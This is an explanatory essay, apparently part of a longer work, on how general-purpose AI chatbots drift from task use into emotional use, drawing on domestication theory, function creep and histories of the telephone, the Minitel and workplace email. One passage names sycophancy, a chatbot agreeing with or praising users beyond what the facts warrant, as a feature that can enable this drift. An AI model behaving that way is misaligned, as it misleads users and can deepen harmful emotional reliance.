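# How general-purpose AI tools come to be used as confidants and companions

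## Two theories of how a tool's use changes

People often use a tool for purposes its maker did not plan. Companies built and sold the telephone, email, the smartphone and the search engine largely for work or information, but people came to use them all for private life. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are a recent example. Companies offer them for many tasks and do not design them mainly for companionship, unlike companion chatbots such as Replika, which their makers design and sell for friendship, romance or emotional support. Yet some people now confide in general-purpose chatbots, and some treat one as a friend or partner.

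An invented example shows how this can begin. An office worker asks the company's AI assistant to soften an angry email to a colleague. The assistant produces a calmer draft and asks whether there is any relevant background. The worker describes a quarrel that has gone on for weeks. The assistant replies with a better draft and a few sentences about how tiring the situation must be. The worker feels comforted and keeps typing.

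The request for a softer email was ordinary task use. Emotional use, which is any exchange in which a person brings feelings, personal troubles or a wish for company to a tool, began when the worker described the quarrel. This was also drift, because the worker moved from task use to emotional use without setting out to. Drift sometimes continues until the tool has an intimate role, meaning a lasting position as confidant, friend or partner. One emotional exchange is not enough for an intimate role, but the assistant would probably hold one if the worker came back most evenings for several months. An intimate role is not necessarily harmful. The harmful case is called emotional reliance, in which a person depends on a tool for comfort or company in a way that displaces other people or damages the person's life.

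The provider is the company that builds and runs the assistant, and the deployer is the organisation that gives it to staff or customers, in this case the employer. Neither decided that the assistant should console this worker about this quarrel, and the worker did not plan it either. Two theories help explain how a tool's use changes in this way. Domestication theory comes from media studies, and the idea of function creep comes from the study of surveillance and technology law.

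### Domestication

Domestication is the process by which users fit a technology into their routines, values and relationships, and in doing so change its meaning. The metaphor comes from the taming of wild animals, as Haddon explained in *Roger Silverstone's legacies* (2007), a short history of the theory. The theory's best-known statement is a 1992 chapter by Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley in *Consuming Technologies*, which dealt with televisions, telephones, video recorders and computers in the home.

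The chapter treats the household as a "moral economy". Members of a household take part in the ordinary economy when they earn money and buy things, but they use those things according to values that come from the household's history and their own lives. Goods therefore change meaning when they enter the home. A shop might sell a computer as an aid to education, and a family might turn it into a games machine with rules about bedtime. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley thought that, as often as not, the household's routines changed much less than the computer did. They also thought these routines mattered a good deal, because people rely on them for what the sociologist Anthony Giddens called "ontological security", a basic confidence or trust in the world.

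The theory divides domestication into four elements. One of them, appropriation, is how a technology gets into the home. For a chatbot, this means opening an account, perhaps paying for it, and deciding what to try it on. Many people stop here. In *Framework Domestication of AI Tools in the Everyday Lives of Croatian Citizens*, Mravunac, Žagi and Petrović (2026) found that 45.5% of Croatians did not use AI tools, mainly because they knew too little about them, had no interest or did not trust them. At work, the employer makes much of the decision to adopt a tool and may add an assistant to the email program, but the worker still has to decide whether to tell it anything personal.

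Objectification concerns where people put a technology, physically and symbolically. *Conceptualizing Re-domestication* (Peil and Röser, 2023) draws on repeated interviews with 25 German couples between 2008 and 2016. In 2008 most of the couples kept the computer they used for the internet in a separate room, such as a study, although wireless connections had been available for years. They did this partly because they associated computers with work and wanted them away from the places where they relaxed. A chatbot's place is on the screen, where it might be in a sidebar of the company's software or on a phone's home screen next to messages from friends. Moving it from the sidebar to the home screen would be a sign that the user now sees it differently.

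Incorporation means fitting a technology into daily routines. The worker in the example might start opening the assistant after every difficult meeting or before going to sleep. Path dependence can then set in, meaning that an early choice about whom or what to confide in makes the same choice more likely later.

The last element, conversion, covers how people display a technology to others and what they convey about themselves by doing so. Someone might recommend a chatbot to a friend or repeat its advice at lunch. Emotional use complicates this, because a person could talk freely to colleagues and family about drafting emails with AI but keep quiet about being consoled by it.

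These elements do not have to come in order. Peil and Röser describe them as an open cycle, in which a change in one can reopen the others. The worker could routinely use the assistant for email long before considering it as a confidant, and confiding in it would start the cycle again.

One difficulty in applying domestication theory to chatbots is that people usually talk to them alone, and nobody else in the house needs to agree to it. Haddon points out that domestication researchers studied the relationships around a medium, including how members of a household negotiated rules and quarrelled over them, while the older "uses and gratifications" tradition asked what individuals wanted from the medium. The theory may fit the workplace better, since colleagues and managers have views about how people use office software. Haddon notes that researchers had already extended it to "professional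 domestication", the fitting of new technologies into existing work arrangements.

### Function creep

Writers on surveillance and data protection had used the term "function creep" for years without analysing it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) was the first paper on the concept itself, and it defines function creep as a change in the proper activity of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

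A system's *proper activity* is what it is supposed to do, which can be narrower than what it is able to do. A student glossary entry on *function creep* gives the example of a hammer, which can break a skull although its function is to hit nails. Kornweitz gives a workplace example in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. A company installs a system to control who can enter its grounds, then later uses it to track attendance or to check whether staff are wearing face masks.

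The change is *imperceptible* if it happens in steps so small that nobody recognises it as a change. Koops observes that the word "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility and stealth. The change is *transformative* if the result differs in kind from the starting point. Suppose the entry system first records when people arrive, then adds up their hours, then sends managers a list of latecomers. Each step looks like a modest extension of the one before, but together they turn a system for controlling entry into one for supervising employees. Koops describes this more generally as non-linear change that looks linear.

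*Contestable* means that people could reasonably object to the change, not that the change is wrong. The word "therewith" ties the objection to the rest of the definition, because a change in kind deserves debate and people cannot debate a change they have not noticed. For example, the authorities in Britain and Norway widened the purposes of police DNA databases in the name of security. The glossary entry on *function creep* lists some of the consequences, including a challenge to the presumption of innocence and some citizens learning of family ties they had not known about.

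Innovation can also change what a system does. Koops distinguishes it from function creep, which is not sufficiently acknowledged as a transformation and so is not discussed. A provider that announced an emotional-support mode for its chatbot, explained how it worked and took criticism would be innovating, even if the mode turned out badly. Function creep also differs from feature creep, which usually refers to a product accumulating more and more features. A word processor that gains many unnecessary buttons is still a word processor, and function creep can happen without any new feature.

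The worker's assistant gained no new feature when it gave comfort. But if the employer keeps transcripts, a system for drafting documents now also holds an account of a private quarrel and the worker's feelings about it. If a manager later searched those transcripts for signs of stress, that would be a much clearer case of function creep than the worker's own use of the assistant.

### Users and operators

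Domestication researchers usually credit users with changing how a tool is used, by taking a product from the market and making it their own. Writers on function creep usually blame operators, who extend a system while the people affected by it are not paying attention. The terms reflect these judgments, since domesticating something sounds like an achievement, whereas "function creep" is, as Koops acknowledges, pejorative.

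Both theories give a role to designers as well as users. Silverstone and Haddon (1996), in *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies*, argued that designers build a product around an imagined user, and that users then complete the design. For example, radio sets of the early 1920s displayed their wires and valves, but manufacturers later hid them in wooden cabinets that suited a living room. Silverstone and Haddon call this "pre-domestication" because the designers had partly adapted the radio to the home in advance. Designers can also misjudge their users. Before Philips launched CD-i, a multimedia player for the home, early market research suggested that the first buyers would be people interested in self-improvement. The actual buyers were different and wanted different software, so the company had to rethink its strategy. In function creep, Kornweitz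 notes, designers may add a new function on purpose or users may discover one by accident.

Users and companies can both contribute to drift at once. In the example, the worker wanted to talk and chose to describe the quarrel. But the provider had built an assistant that asked for background and replied warmly, and the employer had put it inside the email program, where people write to colleagues they are angry with. Explaining the drift by the worker's choice or the companies' decisions alone would leave out part of the cause.

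### What is a general-purpose tool properly for?

Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as a departure from normal operation. Engineers build face recognition and similar systems so that customers can repurpose them, and this adaptability is a core feature. On this view, creep is the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems, and calling it an exception suggests that somebody controlled the system's purpose to begin with. Kornweitz adds that a complaint about creep always measures a system against someone's idea of its correct use, usually that of whoever is dominant.

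One of the essay's cases is meant to show that Koops's definition is too narrow. The United Nations World Food Programme, which uses a biometric database to distribute aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics and defence firm. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared for their safety, because the Assad government might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The World Food Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The system's activity had not changed, but the possibility of a new use put people at risk.

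The objection is serious for general-purpose chatbots. Koops's definition depends on a proper activity, and a product offered for many tasks does not obviously have one. If the provider invites people to ask about anything, it has arguably invited them to seek comfort after a quarrel.

Still, the question may be answerable for a particular deployer. An employer that buys an assistant for drafting and searching documents has a narrower purpose in mind than the provider and can write it down. The worker may have another idea of what the assistant is for. Where these ideas conflict, "contestable" seems the right word, since it implies that the change should be argued over without settling who should win. Kornweitz's objection still holds where it concerns power, because the employer will normally set the baseline in a workplace. An employer could rule that seeking comfort from the assistant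 is improper and that searching transcripts for signs of stress is proper, and staff could reasonably believe the opposite.

A tool's use can also change without crossing any stated boundary. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) distinguishes function creep, in which a system begins to do more than its original design allowed, from a change of direction within the same purpose. The paper's term for the change of direction is also "drift", although it applies the word to institutions, not individual users. Its method of comparing a system's state at successive points in time would also work for a chatbot, whose official purpose could remain "help with many tasks" for years while a growing share of its conversations concerned people's private troubles.

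### Can users tame a product that keeps changing?

Domestication theory faces a different problem: a company can change how a chatbot behaves after people have made it part of their lives, which a family does not expect of its television. This happened to Replika users in 2023, when a series of fixes and algorithmic updates significantly changed how the chatbot responded to them. *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots* analysed posts from a popular Reddit community devoted to Replika and found that users developed various strategies for coming to terms with the changes. It calls these strategies "re-domestication", and concludes that Replika is only "quasi-domesticated" because users constantly have to find new ways to fit it back into their lives.

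A defender of the theory could reply that this is true of every technology. Peil and Röser hold that domestication is never completed. Children grow up, couples separate and new devices arrive, and any of these can lead people to renegotiate an old medium's place or stop giving it one, which researchers call de-domestication. By 2011, for example, slightly more than half of the German couples had brought the internet into living rooms and kitchens, largely because they felt they were losing time together when each sat at a screen in a different room.

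This reply is only partly convincing. The couples changed their arrangements because they wanted to, and they could have left the computer in the study. Replika's users had to respond to a change its maker had made to the chatbot they were attached to. Users can settle into a relationship with a chatbot, but its provider can still change it. If people draw some of their basic sense of security from such a product, as domestication theory suggests they might, an update can disturb that security. It is less certain how far this applies to general-purpose chatbots, because Replika is a companion product and people who post on a forum dedicated to it are probably more attached to it than most users.

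### Five questions for every case

Taken together, the theories and the objections to them suggest five questions to ask about any tool that people have turned to private use.

1. **What was the tool for?** The maker and the organisation that supplied the tool may give different answers.
2. **Who changed its use?** It may have been the users, the maker, the organisation that supplied it, or several of them at once.
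3. **Which feature allowed the change?** The feature may have nothing to do with feelings, such as a low price or a private line. In a chatbot it may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what the facts warrant.
4. **How did the owner respond?** An owner can forbid the new use, tolerate it, charge for it or redesign the tool around it, and users then have to adapt to whatever the owner does.
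5. **Where did use settle?** Peil and Röser allow for periods in which use becomes quite stable, until new circumstances lead people to reconsider it.

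## The telephone and the Minitel

The telephone and the Minitel, a French network of home terminals that ran from the early 1980s until 2012, both started as practical services and came to be used for private talk. Their owners had not planned this use but came to profit from it. American telephone companies first discouraged it for decades, while the French telephone administration took a share of the money almost from the start. Much of the difference came from how they charged for conversations.

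### The telephone as a better telegraph

Alexander Graham Bell introduced his telephone in 1876, and companies sold it mainly as business equipment. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills*, doctors and drugstores bought telephones to process orders, and business owners put one at home so that people could reach them quickly. Early advertisements promised business leaders a "sixth sense" about distant operations. Many businessmen were unconvinced because, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Call of the Future*, they already had letters and the telegraph for complicated information and saw a scratchy voice on a wire as a supplement at best.

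The best-known account of how people came to use the telephone to socialize is the sociologist Claude Fischer's, in the article "Touch Someone" and the book *America Calling* (1992). Fischer argued in the article's French version, *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* (1990), that the telephone's promoters saw it as a direct descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would use it the same way. Telegraph customers paid by the word and kept their messages short. Many of the men who ran AT&T, the company at the head of the Bell telephone system, had come from the telegraph business, Fischer said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator*. Telephone directories carried instructions to subscribers to keep their calls functional and quick.

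Subscribers still used the telephone to chat. In The Saturday Evening Post's *What The Operators Overheard in 1907*, telephone operators describe the calls that came in over a day. Late in the afternoon, women tried to reach the stores before closing time, and at five o'clock wives rang offices to ask whether their husbands were coming home. Between six and seven, most people were too busy to call, but young people joked with each other and arranged to meet.

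In 1909 a telephone company manager surveyed calls and classed 30 percent of them as "idle gossip", with an average length of 7.5 minutes. He disliked such chatter, according to Smithsonian magazine, so the figure partly reflects his opinion of other people's conversations. One manager's survey also cannot show how common social calls were across the country, but it does show why a company would notice them. If the other 70 percent of calls had averaged 2.5 minutes, an invented figure, the gossip would have taken up about 56 percent of the time on the lines.

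### Who paid for a long call

Many subscribers paid a flat rate for unlimited local calls, so a long chat with a neighbour earned the telephone company nothing extra but occupied a line that somebody else might have wanted. Frequent calls also took up the time of operators, who had to connect each one by hand. Sunday Magazine's *Business Before Pleasure on the Wire* quotes a 1919 account of New York, where people made more than three million calls a day and the system could not keep up. Callers waited about ten seconds for an operator to answer and 25 to 30 seconds for a connection. The company could not solve the problem quickly by hiring, since an operator took a year to train.

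A company in this position could ask its customers to be brief or charge them for each call. Two companies outside the Bell system, in Indiana and Oregon, asked their state regulators for permission to add a charge for every call, arguing that women who gossiped at length were damaging the business. Crowds of local people came to the Indiana hearing, and many subscribers testified that they did not mind how long the women talked. The Indiana commission decided it could do nothing. Oregon's commission ruled similarly, although it denounced the gossiping.

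A charge for each local call would have made frequent chatting more expensive, but not necessarily long chatting, because a two-minute call and a forty-minute call could still cost the same. The price of long-distance calls, which the industry called toll calls, rose with their length. A telephone company could therefore welcome a half-hour call between a daughter and her mother in another city, but consider the same conversation a nuisance on a local line.

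The hostility was not only about money. One early critic warned against using the telephone for the "exchange of twaddle between foolish women", and businessmen forbade their wives to tie up the line. The communication scholar Michèle Martin told Smithsonian magazine that the telephone was in some ways liberating for women at home, because it gave them much more social contact without the work of keeping up appearances for a visit. These women soon became its main users, so the companies' complaints about "gossip" were complaints about them, and it is hard to separate the financial objection from contempt for what women talked about.

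### When the companies changed their minds

Accounts differ on when the telephone industry began to welcome social calls. Smithsonian magazine puts the change within a few years of the 1909 survey, and cites a Californian company that advertised the telephone in 1911 as a cure for the loneliness of farmers' wives. Other accounts emphasise the Depression of the 1930s, when the number of telephones in service fell and Bell needed new reasons for people to have one.

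In the WNYC Studios interview, Fischer says that the message to keep calls brief lasted for about the telephone's first half century and began to change in the 1920s. Reed (2000), in a *Book Review* of *America Calling*, gives the same date and describes the evidence, which includes company records and a study of newspaper and magazine advertisements. By this dating, the 1911 advertisement was an early exception, and the Depression campaigns continued a change already under way.

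Fischer gives two causes. One was the car, which spread much faster than the telephone in the 1920s and which people bought largely for pleasure. The other was a change of management, as people from marketing and journalism replaced the old telegraph men. According to Fischer, one of the new leaders told a private conference that the company had been wrong to suppress social conversation, and that it was as if the car industry had told its customers not to drive on Sundays.

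Fischer was probably describing a speech that Arthur Page, who ran AT&T's publicity, gave to a Bell System conference in June 1928. In *Public Relations and Sales*, Page (1928) said that the company's attitude to "frivolous conversation" was about as commercial as a car advertisement asking people to drive only on serious errands. In support, he cited the car industry's 225,000 salesmen and its estimated $120 million of advertising in 1927, against about $3.5 million for the telephone industry. He also thought the old message had taught the public too well that the telephone was a necessity and "not to be trifled with", and that people would take a long time to unlearn this.

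The speech shows that the change was still incomplete in 1928, since Page was arguing against an attitude he had met both inside and outside the company. It also shows how closely the new attitude followed prices. Page conceded that increasing the use of local exchanges was less profitable than expanding other industries, and he did not propose to fill local lines with chatter. The plan was to sell toll calls and "convenience in the home", which meant more and better telephones. Page gave the example of a friend who was remodelling his house and had thought one telephone and another in the kitchen were enough. After a visit from the New York Telephone Company, the friend had about six telephones and an intercom.

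Page wanted people to have a telephone beside a comfortable chair, so they would not have to run to the coat closet or pantry to answer it. Here the seller proposed what domestication researchers would call a change in objectification.

Later advertising dealt with friendship more directly. In a 1931 sales manual, Bell advised people who could not visit their friends to telephone them from time to time, because calls would "keep up the whole intimacy remarkably well". In a 1937 advertisement, AT&T told readers that "Friendship's path often follows the trail of the telephone wire".

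### Did users or advertisers make the telephone sociable?

Fischer credits consumers alone with turning the telephone into a means of socializing, against the resistance of the industry and its salesmen. *America Calling* extends this idea to technology more generally, studying the telephone from the private customer's side and arguing that customers ultimately decide which uses of a technology will prevail. Besides the advertisements, the book draws on a statistical analysis of voter and census records and on case studies of three towns in northern California. Reed finds the argument well supported on the whole but questions the selection of some documents.

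The order of events supports Fischer. Young people were joking on the line in 1907 and a manager was complaining about gossip in 1909, well before AT&T's leaders saw any value in either. The companies' later role is less clear. The Wilson Quarterly, also drawing on *America Calling*, says the telephone's uses spread from business to household errands and then gradually to social calls, "thanks in large part to a vigorous marketing push". The two accounts are compatible if users started social calling and the companies' advertising then brought it to households that had not yet taken it up.

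Customers needed no special feature to talk with a sister on the line they used to order groceries, and under a flat rate the conversation cost them nothing more. The companies' pricing therefore encouraged social calls, even though their directories discouraged them.

### The fears about the telephone

Social calling alarmed some people outside the industry too. In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic fraternal organisation, asked whether the telephone broke up home life and the old practice of visiting friends. Others worried about too much contact. A London writer predicted in 1897 that people would soon be "transparent heaps of jelly to each other", and in 1929 an American professor complained that neighbours could now turn anyone's leisure into a series of interruptions. Some also warned that young women were at risk from suitors who could reach them without going through their parents.

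Fischer found that the gloomy predictions did not come true and that the telephone increased social contact in ways its users generally welcomed. Smithsonian magazine reports that mid-20th-century studies found no sign that the telephone had eroded social contact, and that in some of them people with telephones wrote more letters than people without. People with many friends had more reason both to get a telephone and to write letters, which weakens this last finding, but it still counts against the idea that calls simply replaced older ways of keeping in touch. The hopeful predictions also failed, including one by AT&T's chief engineer in 1907 that a world telephone system would one day join everyone on earth in a single brotherhood.

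Fischer's explanation is that the telephone mostly let people do more of what they already did. In Boston Review he writes that Americans, and especially women, turned both the telephone and the car into "technologies of sociability", although companies had marketed them for other purposes. This is reassuring about devices that connect people to each other, but less informative about AI tools, which answer the user themselves.

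By the middle of the twentieth century, social use of the telephone was an ordinary part of life. The United States had 1.3 million telephones in 1900 and 43 million at the end of the 1950s. Manners had changed much earlier. In 1901 an etiquette writer thought it inexcusable to invite anyone but a very intimate friend to dinner by telephone, but by the 1920s Emily Post, the leading authority on etiquette, accepted such invitations.

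### A telephone book on a screen

France's telephone network was among the worst in the industrialised world in the 1970s, with fewer than seven million lines for 47 million people. A 1978 government report recommended combining telecommunications with computing, partly because French leaders feared dependence on American companies. The result was the Minitel, a small terminal with a screen that plugged into the telephone line. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* describes how users dialled a local gateway, heard a tone and put the handset back on its cradle. They then typed a short code to connect to a service, such as 3615 SNCF for train tickets or 3615 LEMONDE for the newspaper *Le Monde*.

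The first service was an electronic telephone book, which people could try for free. Companies would not join the network without users, and users would not join without services, so the PTT, the ministry that ran the post and the telephones, ordered millions of terminals and offered them to telephone subscribers at no cost. *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* reports 700,000 terminals in service in April 1985 and 1.3 million by the end of that year, of which 1.146 million were on free loan. The government later required people to use the Minitel for some administrative tasks, including university registration. A household could therefore get a terminal for a routine task and find that it also gave access to thousands of other services.

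### A network that charged for time

The PTT billed users for those services through a system named Kiosk, after the newsstands of Paris. Users paid for their time on a service through their telephone bill. The PTT kept about a third of the money and passed the rest to the company that ran the service, which did not have to take card payments, collect debts or know who its customers were.

At first only established publishers could use Kiosk, because the newspaper industry had lobbied to keep others out. Entrepreneurs got around the rule by printing fake newspapers, known as the "ghost press", or by buying access from someone who already had it. The PTT had to approve each service and could have refused these, but IEEE Spectrum reports that it was usually happy to connect them and take its share.

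Kiosk also made the network unusually private. The gateway removed the caller's identity before connecting to a service, so the company running the service saw no name or card number. It received a lump sum for each billing period. The subscriber's telephone bill showed a single charge for all Minitel use, so a husband, parent or employer who opened it could see that somebody had spent a lot but not which services they had used.

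A telephone company charging a flat rate lost money on long conversations, but on the Minitel both the service and the PTT earned more with every minute a user stayed.

### Chat and the pink services

According to a popular story, Minitel chat began at Gretel, a service in Strasbourg, when users started talking to each other through a channel meant for staff to help confused users. IEEE Spectrum's history of the network does not mention Gretel, so the story is safer as an illustration of domestication than as evidence of how chat began.

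The history of 3615 SM is less famous but better documented. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Log On Like It's 1985*, two young doctors, Hannaby and François Lagarde, created it in 1985 as a service for doctors. The letters stood for "serveur médical", or medical server. The service quickly attracted a large general audience and became one of the most popular pay-by-the-minute chat and forum services on the network. Hannaby suspects that the name helped, because "SM" also suggests sadomasochism in both French and English.

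The best-remembered chat services were the *messageries roses*, or "pink" chat rooms, which ranged from fairly conventional dating to openly sexual talk. They were the most lucrative services on the Minitel. Their owners competed through advertisements in print, on television and on billboards, so even people who never used a terminal knew about them. Anonymity was essential to their success, since users could flirt with strangers without giving the service their names or leaving a trace on the bill.

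The owners employed hosts, or *animatrices*, to keep customers online for as long as possible. Many of these hosts were young men posing as women. Some worked for wages, while others were heavy Minitel users who worked in return for free connection time. Software on a personal computer let one host carry on several conversations at once. Some owners also used bots. Xavier Niel, who became a Minitel tycoon, deployed bots that invited users to join them in another chat room.

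A customer who thought a woman was interested in him might thus have been paying by the minute to talk to a man with several other conversations open, or to a program. The deception was profitable because the price depended on time, and chatbots again raise the question of what a company gains from a longer conversation. The hosts kept some users on the services longer, but they did not create the demand. People had wanted to talk to each other on the telephone when the companies were asking them to stop, and the pink services had plenty of willing users.

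Responsibility for the change is harder to assign than with the telephone, because users chose to chat, entrepreneurs built and staffed the chat rooms, and the PTT had designed a billing system that rewarded long sessions and secrecy. The change was also too visible to count as function creep, since billboards advertised it and politicians discussed it.

One minister complained that "fornicatory fellowship" was tarnishing the image of the new technology. But the PTT, which continued to collect its third of the revenue, did not favour some services over others. It excluded a service only for breaking the law, for example by acting as a marketplace for prostitution. Even then, the service was entitled to due process and could sue if the decision was arbitrary.

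### Chat at the office

Offices also had Minitel terminals, and employees using them for work could easily switch to a chat room, including the adult "pink" ones. IEEE Spectrum reports that some people came to use chat as they would the office water cooler, to the dismay of many business owners.

The owners' difficulty came from the bill. The employer paid for the time, but the bill gave only one total, which did not separate an hour of booking train tickets from an hour of flirting. To find out more, an employer would have had to watch the screen. The available account does not include how many employees chatted at work or what they talked about, so we cannot tell from it whether they were confiding in anyone or only passing the time. It does show that employees could use a tool supplied for work for private conversation, without any change to the tool and at the employer's expense.

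### The saved page

Users defended their privacy when the PTT appeared to threaten it. In late 1984 its engineers added a feature to the terminal that saved the last page a user had visited, so that the user could resume an interrupted session. Like a cookie in a web browser, it was meant for convenience. But many terminals were in shared rooms, where the next user could have seen from the saved page what the previous one had been doing.

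Newspaper editorials warned of Big Brother, and people returned some 3,000 terminals in protest. The PTT soon dropped the feature, though many users might have found it handy. The returned terminals were well under one percent of the 700,000 in service a few months later, and the newspapers had a motive to play up the protest because they saw the Minitel as a competitor. But the PTT risked losing more than those terminals, because the network's most profitable services depended on people believing that nobody could see what they did there.

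Minitel use peaked in 1993, when people spent more than 90 million hours on Kiosk services. Use declined as home computers and internet access spread, although hundreds of thousands of people still connected every month through the rest of the decade. By then the Minitel was an ordinary part of daily life, and people used it to chat as well as to get tickets and telephone numbers. Its gateways shut down in 2012.

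## Email and messaging at work

When staff chatted on the Minitel, their employer could see what the chat cost but not what anyone said. Private email usually added nothing to the employer's bill, but it often left a written copy on the employer's computers. Employees used email for private matters as they had used the telephone, and employers and courts then had to decide who could read the messages.

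### Mail on a network for sharing computers

Email between computers began on the ARPANET, which the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) started building in 1969. Programs written for one type of computer rarely ran on another, so each research centre had to recreate software that others already had. ARPA estimated that this duplication more than doubled the national cost of creating and maintaining software. ARPA wanted researchers at one centre to be able to use the programs and machines at another, according to *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), a report by Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that designed the network.

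Messages between people had little part in this plan. Hardy (1996), in *The Evolution of ARPANET email*, examined the early papers of J.C.R. Licklider, the psychologist who first promoted a network at ARPA. They discuss sharing "gigantic memories" and "sophisticated programs" but not people writing to each other. Hardy concludes that nobody anticipated email. This may be too strong, since Feinler and Vittal (2022), in *Email Innovation Timeline*, date the first mention of email as a rationale for the network to October 1967. Still, that mention doesn't show that anyone planned to build it, and a researcher who worked on email wrote in 1976 that its birth had been "unplanned, unanticipated, and unsupported".

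Ray Tomlinson of Bolt Beranek and Newman sent the first network email in 1971. He had combined two existing programs, one that let users of the same computer leave messages for each other, as they had since the 1960s, and one that copied files across the network. He sent the first message to himself on another machine and later thought it had probably said something like "qwertyuiop". In the next message, he announced the service to other users and explained how to write an address with the @ sign.

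Email soon became popular, and Bolt Beranek and Newman called its success the "largest single surprise" of the programme. Its share of the network's traffic is uncertain. Gizmodo's *In the 1970s, Email Was Special* repeats a well-known figure of about 75 percent of data packets in 1974, from a study that ARPA's Stephen Lukasik had commissioned. Crocker (2004), in *questions on arpanet*, recalled hearing through the 1970s and 1980s that most of the traffic came from Telnet, a program for logging in to a distant computer. Both could be true of different years. A 1976 study that Hardy quotes described messages only as the "most visible (if not the heaviest)" part of the traffic. The evidence that researchers came to depend on email is much better than the evidence for any particular percentage.

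The company said this was because the alternatives were poor. Letters took days, and busy people were so hard to reach by telephone that some officials' desks were covered with pink slips reminding them to return calls. An email could go to ten people at any hour and wait until each had time to read it.

For a long time ARPA also provided the network to its contractors as a "free good", so they could experiment without justifying the cost. Free email gave researchers no reason to save it for important matters, just as a flat rate had encouraged telephone subscribers to chat. Researchers also emailed colleagues who worked nearby. Hardy cites an early study in which 60 to 80 percent of ARPANET messages went to people in the same office area.

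### An informal way to write

Licklider and a colleague, Albert Vezza, described the tone of these messages in a 1978 passage reproduced in Living Internet's *Email History*. People could write tersely and type badly, "even to an older person in a superior position", without causing offence. Licklider and Vezza thought this was probably because email's speed made it seem more like the telephone than a letter. They also liked skipping the small talk of a telephone call and having a record of what people had said.

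People also began typing their own messages. Before email, a secretary usually typed office letters, so at least one other person knew their contents. Mail software made replying easy. A sample session in Crocker (1977), *Framework and Functions of the "MS" Personal Message System*, shows a mail program filling in the addresses of a reply, so the user only had to write the text. Crocker thought that ARPANET mail tended to be used informally, and found that it was not unusual for someone to deal with 20 to 50 messages a day.

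Personal messages appeared early. In September 1973 Leonard Kleinrock, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, left his electric razor at a conference in Europe and used the network to ask a colleague to get it back. Gizmodo reports that messages were supposed to be for official business and that Kleinrock felt he was doing something slightly illicit. Others joined mailing lists such as SF-LOVERS, for science fiction, and WINE-TASTERS. SF-LOVERS sometimes produced so many messages that it threatened to jam the network. Administrators generally let such lists continue once users convinced them that the volume of messages was itself an important research problem.

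The lost razor and the wine list were personal but not intimate, but people also expressed feelings by email, including bad ones. One early user told Hardy that it was "easier to get angry over the Net". Hardy thinks quarrels stayed fairly mild because most people on the ARPANET knew each other or had colleagues in common. Companies that adopted email in the 1980s could not always rely on such ties.

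### What early studies counted as emotional

Many researchers expected email to be a poor medium for feelings. *Impacts of Interactivity from Computer-Mediated Communication in an Organizational Setting* (Ku, 1992) reviews the theories behind this view. One concerns social presence, the extent to which people feel that the person they are communicating with is psychologically there. A face-to-face conversation has the most social presence and a business letter has little, because a letter carries no tone of voice or facial expression. By this reasoning, people would use email for simple information and meet in person to negotiate or settle a dispute.

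Steinfield found in the mid-1980s that office employees used email for "socio-emotional purposes" as well as for tasks. According to Ku, these purposes included taking a break from work, keeping in touch and organising social activities. Much of this was ordinary socialising. Emailing colleagues about a drink after work would have counted, although it involved no confiding.

Steinfield also found that employees used email more for tasks if they had easy access to it, had co-workers in other places and thought it useful. People who had used email for longer also used it more for tasks, but not for social purposes. This is mild evidence against the idea that employees start using a work tool for private talk simply because they get used to it. But in a 1988 study by Steinfield, Jin and Ku, experienced users found email easier to use, and people who found it easier used it more socially, so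 experience may still increase social use indirectly.

In *Electronic emotion*, Rice and Love (1987) analysed messages from a public computer conferencing network, where people held group discussions in writing, and found a "moderate" amount of socioemotional content. The percentage did not generally differ between people with different positions in the network, so this content did not come mainly from a few sociable members. "Socioemotional" was a broad term in research on groups. In the psychologist Robert Bales's 1950 scheme for classifying what people say in discussions, it covered agreeing, joking and showing hostility. A socioemotional message could therefore be a compliment or an insult. People might also have written differently to colleagues on an employer's system.

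The best known of the three studies is Sproull and Kiesler's *Reducing Social Context Cues* (1986), a field study based on questionnaires and actual messages from all levels of a Fortune 500 company. Ku describes the company as an office equipment firm whose users sent two messages a day and received 24. Email removes most social context cues, the signs that tell people whom they are dealing with and how to behave, such as a large office, a senior manager's manner or a frown. Sproull and Kiesler expected that without these cues people would think more about themselves, care less about rank and hold back less.

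They found "substantial deregulating effects", meaning that email weakened the usual restraints on what people wrote. They also found that much of the information in the messages would not have been conveyed in any other way. If so, email led people to tell colleagues things they would otherwise have kept to themselves, as well as moving existing conversations onto a screen.

Sproull and Kiesler studied uninhibited behaviour, which can be candid or simply rude. The rude kind, called "flaming", got most of the attention. In one early study, employees reported seeing flaming 33 times a month in workplace email and four times in face-to-face conversation. But the same lack of cues might also help someone admit a difficulty. According to an account of computer conferencing from Columbia University, users who could not see each other felt less threatened and often exchanged "the most intimate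 details".

These studies counted sociable, expressive and unrestrained messages. These categories only partly overlap with emotional use, so none of the studies shows how many employees used email to confide in someone. Together they do show that people expressed feelings through a medium that, according to the leading theories, was too impersonal for that.

### From a ban to limited personal use

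The first rules on private use of email were strict but had little effect. When ARPA handed the ARPANET over to the Defense Communications Agency in July 1975, the two agencies agreed that it would be used "solely for government business", as Bolt Beranek and Newman report. By then people had been sending personal messages for years.

In practice, users and administrators allowed exceptions. A 1982 handbook for new users at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said it was illegal to use the ARPANET for anything that did not directly support government business, but that personal messages, for example to arrange a get-together or say hello, were generally not considered harmful. It did not extend this exception to commercial or political messages.

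Later policies made this tolerance official. NSFNET, the US government-funded network that linked universities and succeeded the ARPANET, prohibited "extensive use for private or personal business" in its 1992 acceptable-use policy, which implied that a little was all right. In 1999 a council of US government technology officials recommended a model policy for federal offices that let employees use office equipment for personal purposes in their own time, provided that the extra cost was minimal and the use did not interfere with work, but they were not to expect any privacy when they did so.

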